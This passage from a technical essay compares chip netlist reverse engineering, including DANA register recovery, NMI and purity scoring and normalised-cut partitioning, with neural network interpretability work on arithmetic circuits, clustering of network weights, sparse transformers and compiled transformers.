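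Neither path has a carry, and the middle features act more like entries in a lookup table than a full adder. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. The graph for its answer contained the same two paths.

The feature for 6 + 9 also works in other contexts, much as any program that needs a sum can use a processor's adder. It is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. If the journal published one volume a year, its base year would be 1959, so predicting the last digit of 1995 means adding 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

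#### An algorithm or a set of heuristics?

Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a different view, from Nikankin and colleagues, that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics in individual neurons rather than with a definite algorithm. The 36 + 59 graph fits this description fairly well, since each path alone gives only part of the answer. But several heuristics that always combine in the same way could also count as an algorithm. A more useful question may be whether the parts form a unit that an analyst could separate from the rest of the model.

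Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a unit in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and could in principle count around a circle of 12. When the researchers patched the result of the addition step into an ordinary addition problem, the model often output 14.

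The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into separate clusters, one for each repeating period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This is the clearest case so far of something like a hardware module in a language model's arithmetic, because a small number of neurons does a definable job for several tasks.

It is less reliable than a hardware module, though. The model answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval was at most 12 months. Many of its mistakes on longer intervals came after the addition. For month questions it got wrong, such as 20 months after October, patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of trials.

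Longer sums show another difference from hardware. In a working chip, the carry wire is 0 or 1 however close the sum is to the next carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers, and they propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If the digits in each of the next two columns to the right add up to 9, the quantity is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, ignoring any columns further right. The true carry is 0, but a slight overestimate makes the model carry 1, and the digit comes out one too high. The model's errors were mostly of this kind, and they were concentrated near the values where the carry changes.

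Other models may add differently. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work that found separate neural circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the waves appear in the number representations of all kinds of language models. In models trained only on addition, however, whether they appear depends on how the numbers are divided into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation varies randomly with the training procedure.

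### Matching networks against a library

Library matching works on chips because engineers reuse standard parts. In 2022, a library of known adders would not have helped explain the modular addition networks, because those adders use columns, bits and carries, which the networks don't have. The networks use trigonometric identities that are centuries old, but nobody had listed them as a way to build an adder.

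Matching by function instead of structure only partly solves this. A researcher can run the network on all 12,769 input pairs and confirm that it adds modulo 113, but this doesn't explain how it adds. To test a part of the network, the researcher first has to know how that part encodes its inputs and outputs. Subramanyan and colleagues could compare a block of logic with a reference adder because both used binary words, but a block of neurons might receive numbers encoded as a helix.

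The wrong encoding can hide a match. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those studies had used a Fourier transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the networks turn out to replace the inputs with their logarithms and apply the familiar addition algorithm. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6), so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 as 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

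The best reply to these difficulties is that networks reuse some parts, so researchers can build the library as they go. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Orla Venn" and later "Orla". An attention head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Venn" records that "Orla" came before. At the second "Orla", the induction head attends to that position and makes "Venn" more likely as the next token.

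This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred in training. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with finding that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information from its prompt. A researcher can look for these heads in a new model by feeding it a random sequence twice and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The search doesn't require knowing what the model's neurons represent.

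The addition algorithm has since become a library entry too. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer that assigns values to variables and adds them. It compared the inputs of the MLP neurons with the sum of two cosines predicted from earlier work, and found a near-perfect match. Feucht and colleagues likewise started from number periods reported in earlier studies. Both searches were much easier than the original discovery, but they could only find an algorithm that was already known.

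Researchers can also insert a known part into a network. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reverse engineered a small model that adds 6-digit numbers and copied its weights into a larger model before training it on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model used the inserted parts for both operations.

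## Recovering registers with DANA, and how recovery is scored

DANA, the tool that Albartus and colleagues published in 2020, groups a chip's flip-flops into registers using only the connections between them and the signals that control them. It doesn't need a library of known parts because it doesn't analyze what the gates compute.

### From gates to groups of flip-flops

DANA starts by tracing each flip-flop's output through the gates until it reaches other flip-flops, which are its successors. It then replaces the gates with arrows from each flip-flop to its successors, so an adder and a multiplexer can produce the same arrows.

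A small example design has four 4-bit registers, a, b, y and z. Registers a and b hold inputs from outside, and each has its own signal for loading a new value. On every clock cycle, y stores a + b and z stores a copy of a. The lowest bit of y depends on one bit of a and one of b, while the highest depends on all eight bits because of carries. Each bit of z depends only on the matching bit of a. No two flip-flops in y and z have the same set of predecessors, so a search for identical sets can't group any of them.

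Grouping by control signals works better. It finds a and b but puts y and z together because neither has a load signal. DANA can then compare predecessor groups instead of single flip-flops. Every bit of y has predecessors in both a and b, and every bit of z has a predecessor only in a, so a second step can correctly split the group of eight into y and z.

DANA calls such steps passes and has nine of them. Four of them merge groups that have the same predecessors or successors, and do this once or repeatedly. Two others split groups whose members have different predecessors or successors, two merge groups by the number of predecessors or successors, and one merges groups by control signals. DANA runs every sequence of two passes separately, which produces many competing groupings.

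To avoid implausible merges, DANA only groups flip-flops that have the same clock and control signals and belong to the same stage, which is an estimate of where they come in the flow of data. To estimate stages, it assumes that a flip-flop's successors all share a stage, and that its predecessors do too, then separates flip-flops that feed each other. It can't count steps from the chip's inputs because a processor may have no input except the clock.

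DANA reduces the competing groupings to one by a vote. It counts how many groupings contain each group and considers the groups whose counts are within 10% of the highest. It picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, discards the candidates that conflict with it, and repeats until every group has been picked or discarded. The result becomes the starting point for another round of passes, and DANA stops when a round repeats an earlier result.

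The 10% and the minimum of eight are thresholds built into DANA, although Albartus and colleagues stress that the user doesn't have to choose any and criticise earlier tools for requiring it. In the small design, y and z are both below the minimum and the merged group isn't, so a close vote would wrongly favour the merged group. The documentation page *Dataflow Analysis* describes a setting for the minimum size in the current version. That version can also start from registers or adders found by other tools, and group other elements, such as multiplexers.

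DANA wouldn't work unchanged on most neural networks. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has the same predecessors and successors, so the passes would merge the whole layer into one group. A researcher could delete the weak connections first, but would then have to choose a cutoff.

### Ignoring the shape of the logic

WordRev and ReBERT group bits that have similar logic around them. Albartus and colleagues tried this too, merging and splitting groups by the shape of the logic between flip-flops, but it made the results worse. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that synthesis can give bits of the same word different logic, as it did in the first section's 4-bit adder, whose four slices ended up with three different structures. The experiment shows only that this information didn't help when added to DANA's other passes, so it might still be useful in a tool built around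 it. DANA did benefit from a much cruder measure of similarity, the number of predecessors and successors.

### Purity and normalised mutual information

Researchers score a grouping by comparing it with the ground truth, the registers in the designer's source code. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook chapter, defines two of the usual measures. To compute purity, researchers match each recovered group with the true register that contributes the most flip-flops to it, then calculate the share of all flip-flops that belong to the register matched with their group.

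Purity has an obvious weakness, because a tool that leaves every flip-flop in its own group scores a perfect 1. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is meant to correct this. It uses entropy, which for a grouping is the average number of bits of information needed to say which group a randomly chosen flip-flop is in. If group i contains a fraction pᵢ of the flip-flops, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

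The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing a flip-flop's recovered group reduces the uncertainty about its true register. For a recovered grouping P and a ground truth T,

NMI = I(P, T) / ((H(P) + H(T)) / 2)

Registers y and z from the small design make a simple test. Each has four flip-flops, so H(T) is 1 bit.

| Recovered groups | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| y and z, both correct | 1 | 1 |
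| y correct, z split into two halves | 1 | 0.8 |
| One bit of z placed with y | 0.875 | 0.56 |
| Every flip-flop alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| y and z merged | 0.5 | 0 |

When the tool merges y and z, a flip-flop's group gives no information about its true register, so I is 0. When every flip-flop is in its own group, the group determines the register, so I is 1 bit. The eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits and the true registers have an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is 2 bits and the NMI is 0.5. Dividing by the larger entropy instead would give 0.33, so scores are comparable only if they use the same normalisation.

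An NMI of 0.5 is high for a tool that has grouped nothing, and the problem gets worse on larger chips. On a chip with 700 registers of 32 bits each, leaving every flip-flop in its own group scores 0.79. An NMI of 0.9 on such a chip is still a real achievement, but it should be compared with a baseline of about 0.8 instead of zero.

Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018), in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, proposed NMI as a common standard because earlier papers had used measures that suited their own methods. One of the methods they tested follows known words forward through the netlist and groups wires with similar fan-in cones. On an encryption design with 6,720 flip-flops in 405 words, its NMI averaged 0.76 at every search depth. If their published entropy for the design uses natural logarithms, putting every flip-flop in its own group would also score 0.76, so the method's score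 isn't evidence that it found real words, though it may have.

*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) identifies two causes of bias. NMI ignores the information in the table that records how the recovered groups overlap with the true ones. If the recovered groups are eight single flip-flops, all the information about which register each one belongs to is in that table. NMI also divides by a quantity that depends on the algorithm's own output. In the paper's tests of popular algorithms for finding communities in networks, these biases significantly affected which algorithm seemed best.

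### Results on nine designs

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs and reported both purity and NMI. They synthesised each design once for an FPGA and once for a custom chip. The table gives the custom-chip results, first for DANA alone and then after they gave it the expected register sizes, which an analyst can often get from a datasheet.

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI | Purity | NMI with sizes | Purity with sizes |
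|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, encryption | 6,720 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DES, encryption | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PRESENT, encryption | 151 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| RSA, encryption | 8,715 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SHA-3, hashing | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| edge, 32-bit processor | 2,929 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| ibex, 32-bit processor | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
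| open8, 8-bit processor | 208 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| OpenTitan, security chip | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

DANA processed the largest design, OpenTitan, in under three minutes on a server and 16 minutes on a laptop. The expected register sizes helped most with the encryption and hashing designs and made almost no difference for the processors.

AES shows most clearly why combining several clues helps. All its flip-flops share the same clock and control signals, so DANA had to rely on the stages and the connections. Meade and colleagues had tested grouping by control signals alone, which averaged an NMI of 0.90 on a small RSA design but only 0.19 on their AES design.

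#### Why DES scored so low

DES encrypts data in 16 rounds, and each round in this design has its own 56-bit register for the key and two 32-bit registers for the halves of the data. When DANA wasn't given the expected register sizes, it merged the three into one 120-bit register per round.

If DANA made this mistake in all 16 rounds and made no other mistakes, the purity would be 56/120, or 0.47, and the NMI would be 0.84. The measured scores were 0.48 and 0.84, so this repeated mistake accounts for nearly all of the loss. An analyst would still have seen a chain of 16 equal blocks, the overall structure of the cipher. When DANA was given the expected register sizes, it separated the three registers in each round.

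SHA-3 had the opposite problem. DANA found the main 1,600-bit register but split another large register into pieces of about 32 bits. Purity stayed at 0.99 because the pieces didn't mix different registers, but NMI fell to 0.67. The pieces were connected only to each other and to the main register, so an analyst could still have recognised them as a unit.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Synthesis can preserve register names from the source code. Albartus and colleagues kept these names in their test netlists but hid them from DANA. Afterwards, a script grouped the flip-flops by name to form the ground truth, so 32 flip-flops named as bits of one register became one 32-bit register.

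They call this ground truth an approximation because it depends on how the designer wrote the source. Meade and colleagues add that a wire can belong to more than one word, for example when synthesis merges two signals that always have the same value. A ground truth that puts each wire in exactly one word cannot record this.

Albartus and colleagues conclude that high purity and high NMI together reliably indicate good recovery, but that somewhat lower scores don't show whether recovery was good or bad. An analyst of an unknown chip can't compute these scores, because they require the original register names. Ordinary trained networks also lack a known answer to score against, which is why some interpretability researchers test their methods on networks whose algorithm is already known.

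### Judging the output without a score

Without a score, an analyst has to judge recovered registers by whether they make sense and help with the next task. Albartus and colleagues tried this on OpenTitan. Its public documentation lists support for AES-256 encryption and SHA-256 hashing, so they looked for registers of the sizes these algorithms need.

AES-256 uses a 256-bit key and works on 128 bits of data at a time. In DANA's output, one 256-bit register fed itself and a 128-bit register, and nothing flowed back from the smaller register. This fits a key that changes every round and is mixed into the data. The official specification confirmed the guess. It also showed that another 256-bit register in the same group, whose purpose had been unclear, held a key for decryption.

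The researchers made one wrong prediction about the hashing hardware. They expected a 512-bit message register in the part that authenticates messages, but the specification describes sixteen 32-bit registers. DANA had recovered these sixteen, but the researchers found them only after looking at what fed the hashing registers they had already identified.

Knowing a register's expected size can also shorten the search for it. OpenTitan's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, has 31 bits. When Albartus and colleagues set DANA to favour registers of that size, they narrowed the search from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

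The arrows between registers can also reveal tampering. The researchers modified the AES design with a Trojan that outputs the secret key when it receives a particular input. DANA's output then contained a direct path from the key register to the output register, which a designer would know shouldn't exist. These examples reflect an analyst's real work better than an NMI score does, but the researchers chose the targets themselves and had good documentation for both designs.

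### Few published results can be reproduced

Scores are also hard for other researchers to check. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers and found that 31 reported a public artifact, such as a program or a dataset. Two of those papers shared an artifact, so there were 30 in total, and five were no longer accessible. The evaluators spent at least six hours on an artifact before giving up.

All 20 available tools ran, but only six ran without problems. Eighteen papers had both a working tool and results specific enough to test, and the evaluators reproduced key results for seven of them. Most of the other attempts failed because the netlists, the labelled data or the program that computes the scores was missing. Nobody outside the original team can confirm the published results in those cases, though they may still be correct. Albartus and colleagues avoided part of this problem by publishing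 DANA's code and test netlists.

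## Dividing netlists and neural networks into modules

DANA recovers registers, which are small parts of a chip. A module such as a processor core or an encryption unit contains many registers and the gates between them, and an analyst who wants to study one module at a time must first find its boundary. Many methods for this assume that connections are denser inside a module than across its boundary. Baehr's slides from a 2019 chip-design conference state this as "Submodules are more interconnected." Researchers have tried the same idea on neural networks, treating large weights as strong connections.

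### The normalised cut

An algorithm based on this assumption needs a score for each possible division into groups. It could simply count the connections between groups, but then cutting off a single gate that hangs from the rest by one wire would look as good as separating two large modules. The normalised cut, or n-cut, which *GANC* (2011) credits to Shi and Malik, corrects for this by taking the size of the groups into account:

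n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total weight of the connections that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the total weight of the connections attached to the group's members. A connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the connections leaving each group make up a small share of its volume.

For example, six gates might form two triangles, with one wire joining a corner of each. Every connection has weight 1. In each triangle, two corners have two connections and the third has three, so each triangle's volume is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The joining wire is the only connection between the triangles, so the n-cut for dividing the gates into these two triangles is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29.

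If a seventh gate is attached to one of the triangles by a single wire, cutting off that gate breaks one connection, and so does separating the triangles. But cutting off the gate gives an n-cut of 1/1 + 1/15 = 1.07, while separating the triangles gives 1/9 + 1/7 = 0.25.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) also gives a simple interpretation of the n-cut. If you pick one of the groups at random, then pick a connection attached to it, with heavier connections more likely, the chance that the connection leaves the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For the two triangles, that chance is 1/7.

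Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works on large graphs. Spectral clustering finds an approximate answer. It builds a matrix called the normalised Laplacian from the connections and computes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups wanted. Each eigenvector gives every node a number, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar numbers. For the two triangles, the first eigenvector gives all six nodes the same number. The second gives 1, 1 and 0.59 to one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 to the other, so the sign separates them. In general, the algorithm treats each node's k numbers as coordinates and sorts the resulting points into k clusters.

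### Finding blocks in a netlist

Karadağ and colleagues describe several attempts to find a chip's functional blocks this way. Couch and colleagues used an approximation of the normalised cut. Cakir and Malik used the eigenvalues of the connection matrix, and Weber and colleagues applied graph clustering algorithms. Werner and colleagues combined graph clustering with other structural properties and visual inspection of the netlist.

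In *Revealing Cluster Hierarchy in Gate-level ICs Using Block Diagrams* (2019), Cakir and Malik describe a tool that takes a netlist and a block diagram giving the relative size of each block. The tool assigns each gate a position in a geometric space, clusters the positions, and matches the clusters to the blocks. It matched over 90% of gates to the correct block on designs that included the open-source processor OpenSparc T1.

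The block diagram makes the problem much easier because it gives the tool the number and sizes of the blocks. An analyst may have one when checking a known design for tampering, the use Cakir and Malik had in mind, but probably not for an unfamiliar chip. A tool could also score 90% and still miss a small block entirely. The Trojan that Subramanyan and colleagues planted in the oc8051, for example, added only 25 gates.

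Even with perfect clustering, it isn't obvious what size of group to look for, because a division into cores and a division into registers can both be correct. Meade and colleagues point out that a system-on-chip consists of large design blocks, which contain modules, which contain words, and that an analyst can partition the netlist at any of these levels.

Design tools usually place related gates close together to keep wires short and signals fast, so an analyst who recovers a netlist from images of a chip can also use each gate's position to group gates. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (2023) uses proximity to identify words. The neurons in a fully connected layer have no such positions.

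#### What optimisation does to the boundaries

Flattening a design removes its module labels but doesn't have to change the gates. Optimisation across module boundaries changes them and can leave a gate that belongs to two modules.

Suppose each of the two triangles contains a gate that computes the same function of the same chip inputs, and that neither gate is at an end of the joining wire. Synthesis can delete one of them and use the other for both triangles. This leaves five gates, with the shared gate connected to the other four. The best n-cut rises from 2/7 to 3/9 + 3/5 = 14/15, or 0.93. Two divisions achieve this score, one with the shared gate in the first triangle and one with it in the second. The netlist no longer has a clean boundary between the two modules that remain in the source code.

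For this reason, Karadağ and colleagues criticise tests on netlists in which synthesis hasn't merged logic across modules. Methods can look better on these netlists than they would on an ordinary chip. Optimisation also affects word-finding tools. Meade and colleagues note that under one synthesis setting, WordRev could follow only four bits of some six-bit words.

Merging may matter less for very large blocks. When Subramanyan and colleagues used reset signals to divide BigSoC into its cores, very few gates ended up in more than one core. This suggests that the boundaries between the cores had mostly survived, though it doesn't show that a clustering algorithm would have found the same cores.

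### Clusters in a network's weights

Filan and colleagues applied spectral clustering to trained networks. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, so a negative weight counts the same as a positive one of the same size. The method doesn't require running the network, so it is like analysing a netlist without simulating it.

A network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the arrangement of its weights is probably responsible.

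The main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Some of the training runs used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to 0 during training, and some ended with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and trained five networks for each method:

| Training method | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
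|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The first four rows show that these networks are only slightly more clusterable than chance. With pruning and dropout, the n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of the connection weight attached to an average group goes to other groups, compared with about 77% in the shuffled copies. A chip designer would hardly call a block self-contained if 70% of its wiring went elsewhere.

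The last row is harder to explain. Networks trained with the penalty became far more clusterable when shuffled, even though the penalty pushes small weights towards 0, which might be expected to favor clustering in the trained networks. Filan and colleagues describe the effects of such penalties as irregular.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, reports that dropout consistently lowered the n-cut, the opposite of what was expected. For a given dataset and training method, n-cut was roughly unrelated to accuracy, so the more modular networks weren't noticeably better at the task.

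The results also depend on the number of groups. Nearly all the pruned digit networks beat all of their shuffled copies when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none did when divided into 2. The weights therefore contain some local structure but no clear division into halves.

#### Image networks and the role of architecture

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, gave mixed results. Small ones mostly didn't beat their shuffled copies, with or without pruning. A medium-sized one beat its shuffled copies reliably only when trained with both dropout and pruning.

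Each of six larger networks, which other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet photographs, had a lower n-cut than at least 98 of its 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut, 2.91, which means that only about 24% of an average group's connection weight went to other groups. But its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, and shuffling the weights preserves the parallel branches that engineers designed into the network. Nearly all of its modularity on this measure therefore comes from those branches and the overall distribution of its weights, rather than from how training arranged the weights.

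### Ablating the clusters

A group of strongly connected neurons doesn't necessarily do a distinct job. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups do distinct jobs in several image classifiers. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

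One test measured how much a network's accuracy fell when a group was ablated. An unusually large number of the clusters were more important than nearly all of their random counterparts, but the average effect varied between networks. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, ablating a cluster found from the weights did roughly 50% more damage than ablating a random group. In a similar network trained on a smaller image collection, it did only about half as much damage as ablating a random group. The clustering had found some important groups in that network, along with many that hardly mattered.

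In another test, Hod and colleagues generated an image to activate all of a group's neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole group, the group's neurons probably respond to related features. The clusters generally did better than random groups, especially in the larger networks.

The clusters did not specialise in particular classes of image, such as dogs or cars. Ablating a cluster in VGG-16 affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random group did. The clusters could still be modules, because a group of neurons that detects curves or fur could serve many classes, as an adder serves many programs. But neither test identifies what a cluster computes, and Hod and colleagues recommend their methods only for finding groups that deserve closer study.

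Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on correlations between activations. This is encouraging for a netlist analyst, because it means the wiring alone contained about as much information about these groups as recordings of the network's activity.

### Training networks to have modules

If ordinary training produces weak modules, researchers can try to strengthen them. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. These eigenvalues are low when a network divides easily. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

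Another method needs less computation because it changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, weakened the connections between neurons with different tags, and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. They then trained the network as usual. In pruned networks trained on digits, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. It had much less effect on convolutional networks.

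A digit classifier can therefore work just as well with much stronger divisions than training normally gives it. However, the experimenters chose the groups at random before training. A low n-cut afterward shows that the network kept much of the imposed structure, but not that each group performs a separate task.

#### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from late 2025, takes a more direct approach by training small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be exactly 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, just as a gate has only a few inputs, which removes one of the main obstacles to treating a network like a netlist.

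The researchers then gave the models simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The neural circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models of similar ability.

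In the quotation task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second's output to the position where the closing mark belongs. This circuit is about as easy to read as a small piece of a labelled netlist.

These neural circuits are not quite modules in the netlist sense, because the researchers started from a task and kept whatever it needed, whereas a partitioning tool starts from the connections and divides up the whole system. Two tasks can share neurons, and a part that is essential for one task may have most of its connections outside that task's circuit. The method also relies on sparse models, which need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions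 of nonzero weights.

#### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

Parameter decomposition doesn't assign neurons to groups at all. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which is meant to carry out one mechanism. Consider a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

neuron 1 = x₁ + x₂

neuron 2 = x₁ − x₂

Both neurons use both inputs, so no division of the neurons separates the processing of x₁ from that of x₂. The weights separate easily:

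| | Weights on x₁, x₂ in neuron 1 | Weights on x₁, x₂ in neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Component A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Component B | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

The two components add up to the original layer. When x₂ is 0, deleting component B changes nothing.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method for finding such components in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including some in which several features shared the same neurons and one that was spread across layers. A successor from largely the same group, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), divides each weight matrix into simpler pieces and is easier to scale and tune.

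Parameter decomposition has no close equivalent in hardware. A gate shared by two modules computes the same function for both and has no weights to divide between them. If parameter decomposition turns out to be the right approach for large networks, a tool that puts each neuron in one group would divide them into the wrong kind of part.

### Erased hierarchy and absent hierarchy

*Highway to HAL* suggests that graph algorithms can help restore some of the module boundaries and hierarchy that a flat netlist lacks. A chip's designers wrote modules and synthesis erased them, so a tool that finds no modules in a processor has missed something. Some boundaries may be impossible to recover, as with the shared gate above, but a researcher can check the tool's results against the source code.

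A trained network has no source code that could show whether it contains modules. If a tool finds none, the tool may have failed, or the network may not have any. This is the most serious objection to using netlist partitioning as a model for interpretability, and it applies equally to decompilation.

One reason to still expect training to produce modules is that computing a useful quantity once and reusing it takes fewer neurons than computing it many times. Filan and colleagues trained networks to output 512 polynomials at once, all built from the same eight terms in x and y (such as x²y) and a constant, with each term appearing in half of the polynomials. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. This gap is about four times the gap for networks trained on digits with the same method.

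The structure of a task may also encourage modules. In another experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would make sense to process each half separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies when the digits were unrelated, but only 0.11 below when they were the same.

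Sparsity is a third reason. Filan and colleagues cite work suggesting that pressure to minimise connections leads to modularity in biology, and pruning lowered the n-cuts of their networks. Chip designers have reason to keep wires short, and teams of engineers need boundaries to divide up the work, but ordinary training doesn't penalise connections for joining distant parts of a network.

Other results are evidence against modules. Filan and colleagues expected a network trained on two kinds of image to use a different region for each, and so to have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either kind alone. They mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The pruned networks trained on this mixture had n-cuts between 7.96 and 8.26, compared with 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

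Networks might also have modules that weight clustering is badly suited to finding. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama are all in one layer, and neurons in the same layer have no direct connections, so a clustering algorithm could group them only through their connections to other layers. Feucht and colleagues found them by studying addition, much as OpenAI's researchers started from a task.

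#### Clustering a network that has learned nothing

A spectral clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the user asks for even when there are no modules, and nothing in its output shows that the groups are meaningless. Filan and colleagues tested this by training networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks' accuracy stayed at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten labels, but the algorithm still divided each network into 12 groups. After pruning, the average n-cut was 9.34, lower than the 10.2 to 10.4 of an untrained network. The shuffled copies averaged 9.33, so pruning alone explained the drop, and it was not evidence of modules.

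Comparison with shuffled copies exposed that false result, but it doesn't rule out every kind of mistake. Filan and colleagues also reduced the noise dataset to 3,000 images, few enough for a network to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout learned every label and had lower n-cuts than any of their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly below the 8.88 of networks that had learned to recognise digits. By this measure, the networks that memorised random labels were as modular as the digit networks, even though random labels have no sub-tasks for separate modules to handle.

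## Testing interpretability on networks whose algorithm is known

Trained networks come with no ground truth for checking interpretability tools, so some researchers choose an algorithm first and then produce weights that carry it out. They can then check a tool's output against that algorithm, much as DANA's output could be scored against the designers' register names.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

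Researchers often write the algorithm in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced as a simple model of what a transformer can compute. A RASP variable holds one value for each input token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation selects positions for each token and averages a variable over them, as an attention head does.

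Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first converts the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. The first line becomes an MLP block, and the other two lines become one attention head. Next, Tracr assigns these parts to layers and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token that all the layers read from and add to. Finally, it writes out the weights.

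The residual stream for this program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input x, a, c, x, the layers do the following:

| Layer | Operation | Values written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | None |
| MLP 1 | Tests whether each token is x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | Averages `is_x` over the tokens so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | None |

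The two idle layers are there because Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

At the third token, c, the program selects the first three positions. The attention head gives each of them a score of 1 and the last position a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. Attention turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score, so the three selected positions get almost exactly 1/3 each and the last gets almost 0. The values at the selected positions are 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 1/3.

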